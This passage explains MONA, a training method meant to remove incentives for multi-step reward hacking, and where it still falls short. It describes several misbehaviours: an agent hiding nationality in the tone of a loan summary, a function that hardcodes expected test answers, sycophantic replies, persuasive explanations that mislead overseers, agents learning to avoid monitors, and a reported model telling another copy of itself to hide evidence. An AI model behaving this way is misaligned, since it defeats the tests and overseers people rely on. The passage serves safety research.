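Information about outcomes would make approval more accurate, but it can bring back the incentive that MONA removes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan applications. They gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the resulting reward as approval in place of an overseer's judgment. Although the agent's update covered only one step, the agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because a favourable tone influenced the copy's decision.

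The MONA paper ranks possible overseers by how much their approval depends on results. The safest overseer predicts whether a step would help if the overseer had to finish the task itself. Predicting how well the agent would do is nearly as safe. Asking a stronger forecaster, such as a team of researchers or a prediction market, allows more ambitious plans but is riskier. For example, traders might notice a hidden hint in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning the hint, and the overseer would then approve the summary. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier still. If the overseer waits for the real result and passes it back as approval, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

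Feedback on the current step can be harmless even when it is wrong. A careless overseer might approve a click on the wrong link while an agent is booking a restaurant table. If the overseer can see the page that opens, it can approve going back as the next step. The agent would be slow but still useful. Problems arise when the credit for a step depends on results that the agent can arrange several steps ahead.

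### What an approved step can still get wrong

MONA does not prevent a cheat that fits into one step. In the coding task, the agent's last action is to write the function, and its reward is the share of tests passed. Even if the agent has written two honest tests for the delivery charge, it can write a function that simply returns the two expected answers and get the full reward at once. To prevent this, the trainer would need to hide some tests or have somebody read the code. MONA also does not prevent a chatbot from agreeing with whatever its user believes, since a single flattering reply can get high approval.

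The size of a step therefore matters. An overseer can probably read a step that is a single edit to a file, but if a step is a finished program of 10,000 lines, the agent could hide a multi-stage cheat inside it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. Smaller steps require more judgements, which makes training more expensive.

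An agent can also earn approval by being persuasive. Letting it explain each step helps the overseer understand good ideas, but training will also favour explanations that make poor ideas sound good. Fooling an overseer about one small step is probably harder than fooling it about the result of several weeks' work, though this depends on how much of the step the overseer can check.

Removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour. A model may have learned to cheat in earlier training, and MONA corrects this only if the steps involved earn less reward than the alternatives. A myopic agent can also take the first step of a cheat by accident, because that step looks useful. A shorter horizon does not always make an agent less effective. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps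 ahead loses 91.

In January 2025, MONA's creators advised against using it on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They warned that this would become less reliable if developers also trained agents against their monitors. An agent that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it cheating can learn to avoid being caught instead of stopping. By June 2026, METR was reporting a model that cheated and sometimes tried to conceal its misbehaviour, including by instructing another copy of itself to hide the evidence. MONA has not yet been tested on agents that capable, and its published experiments use two-step language tasks and small grids.
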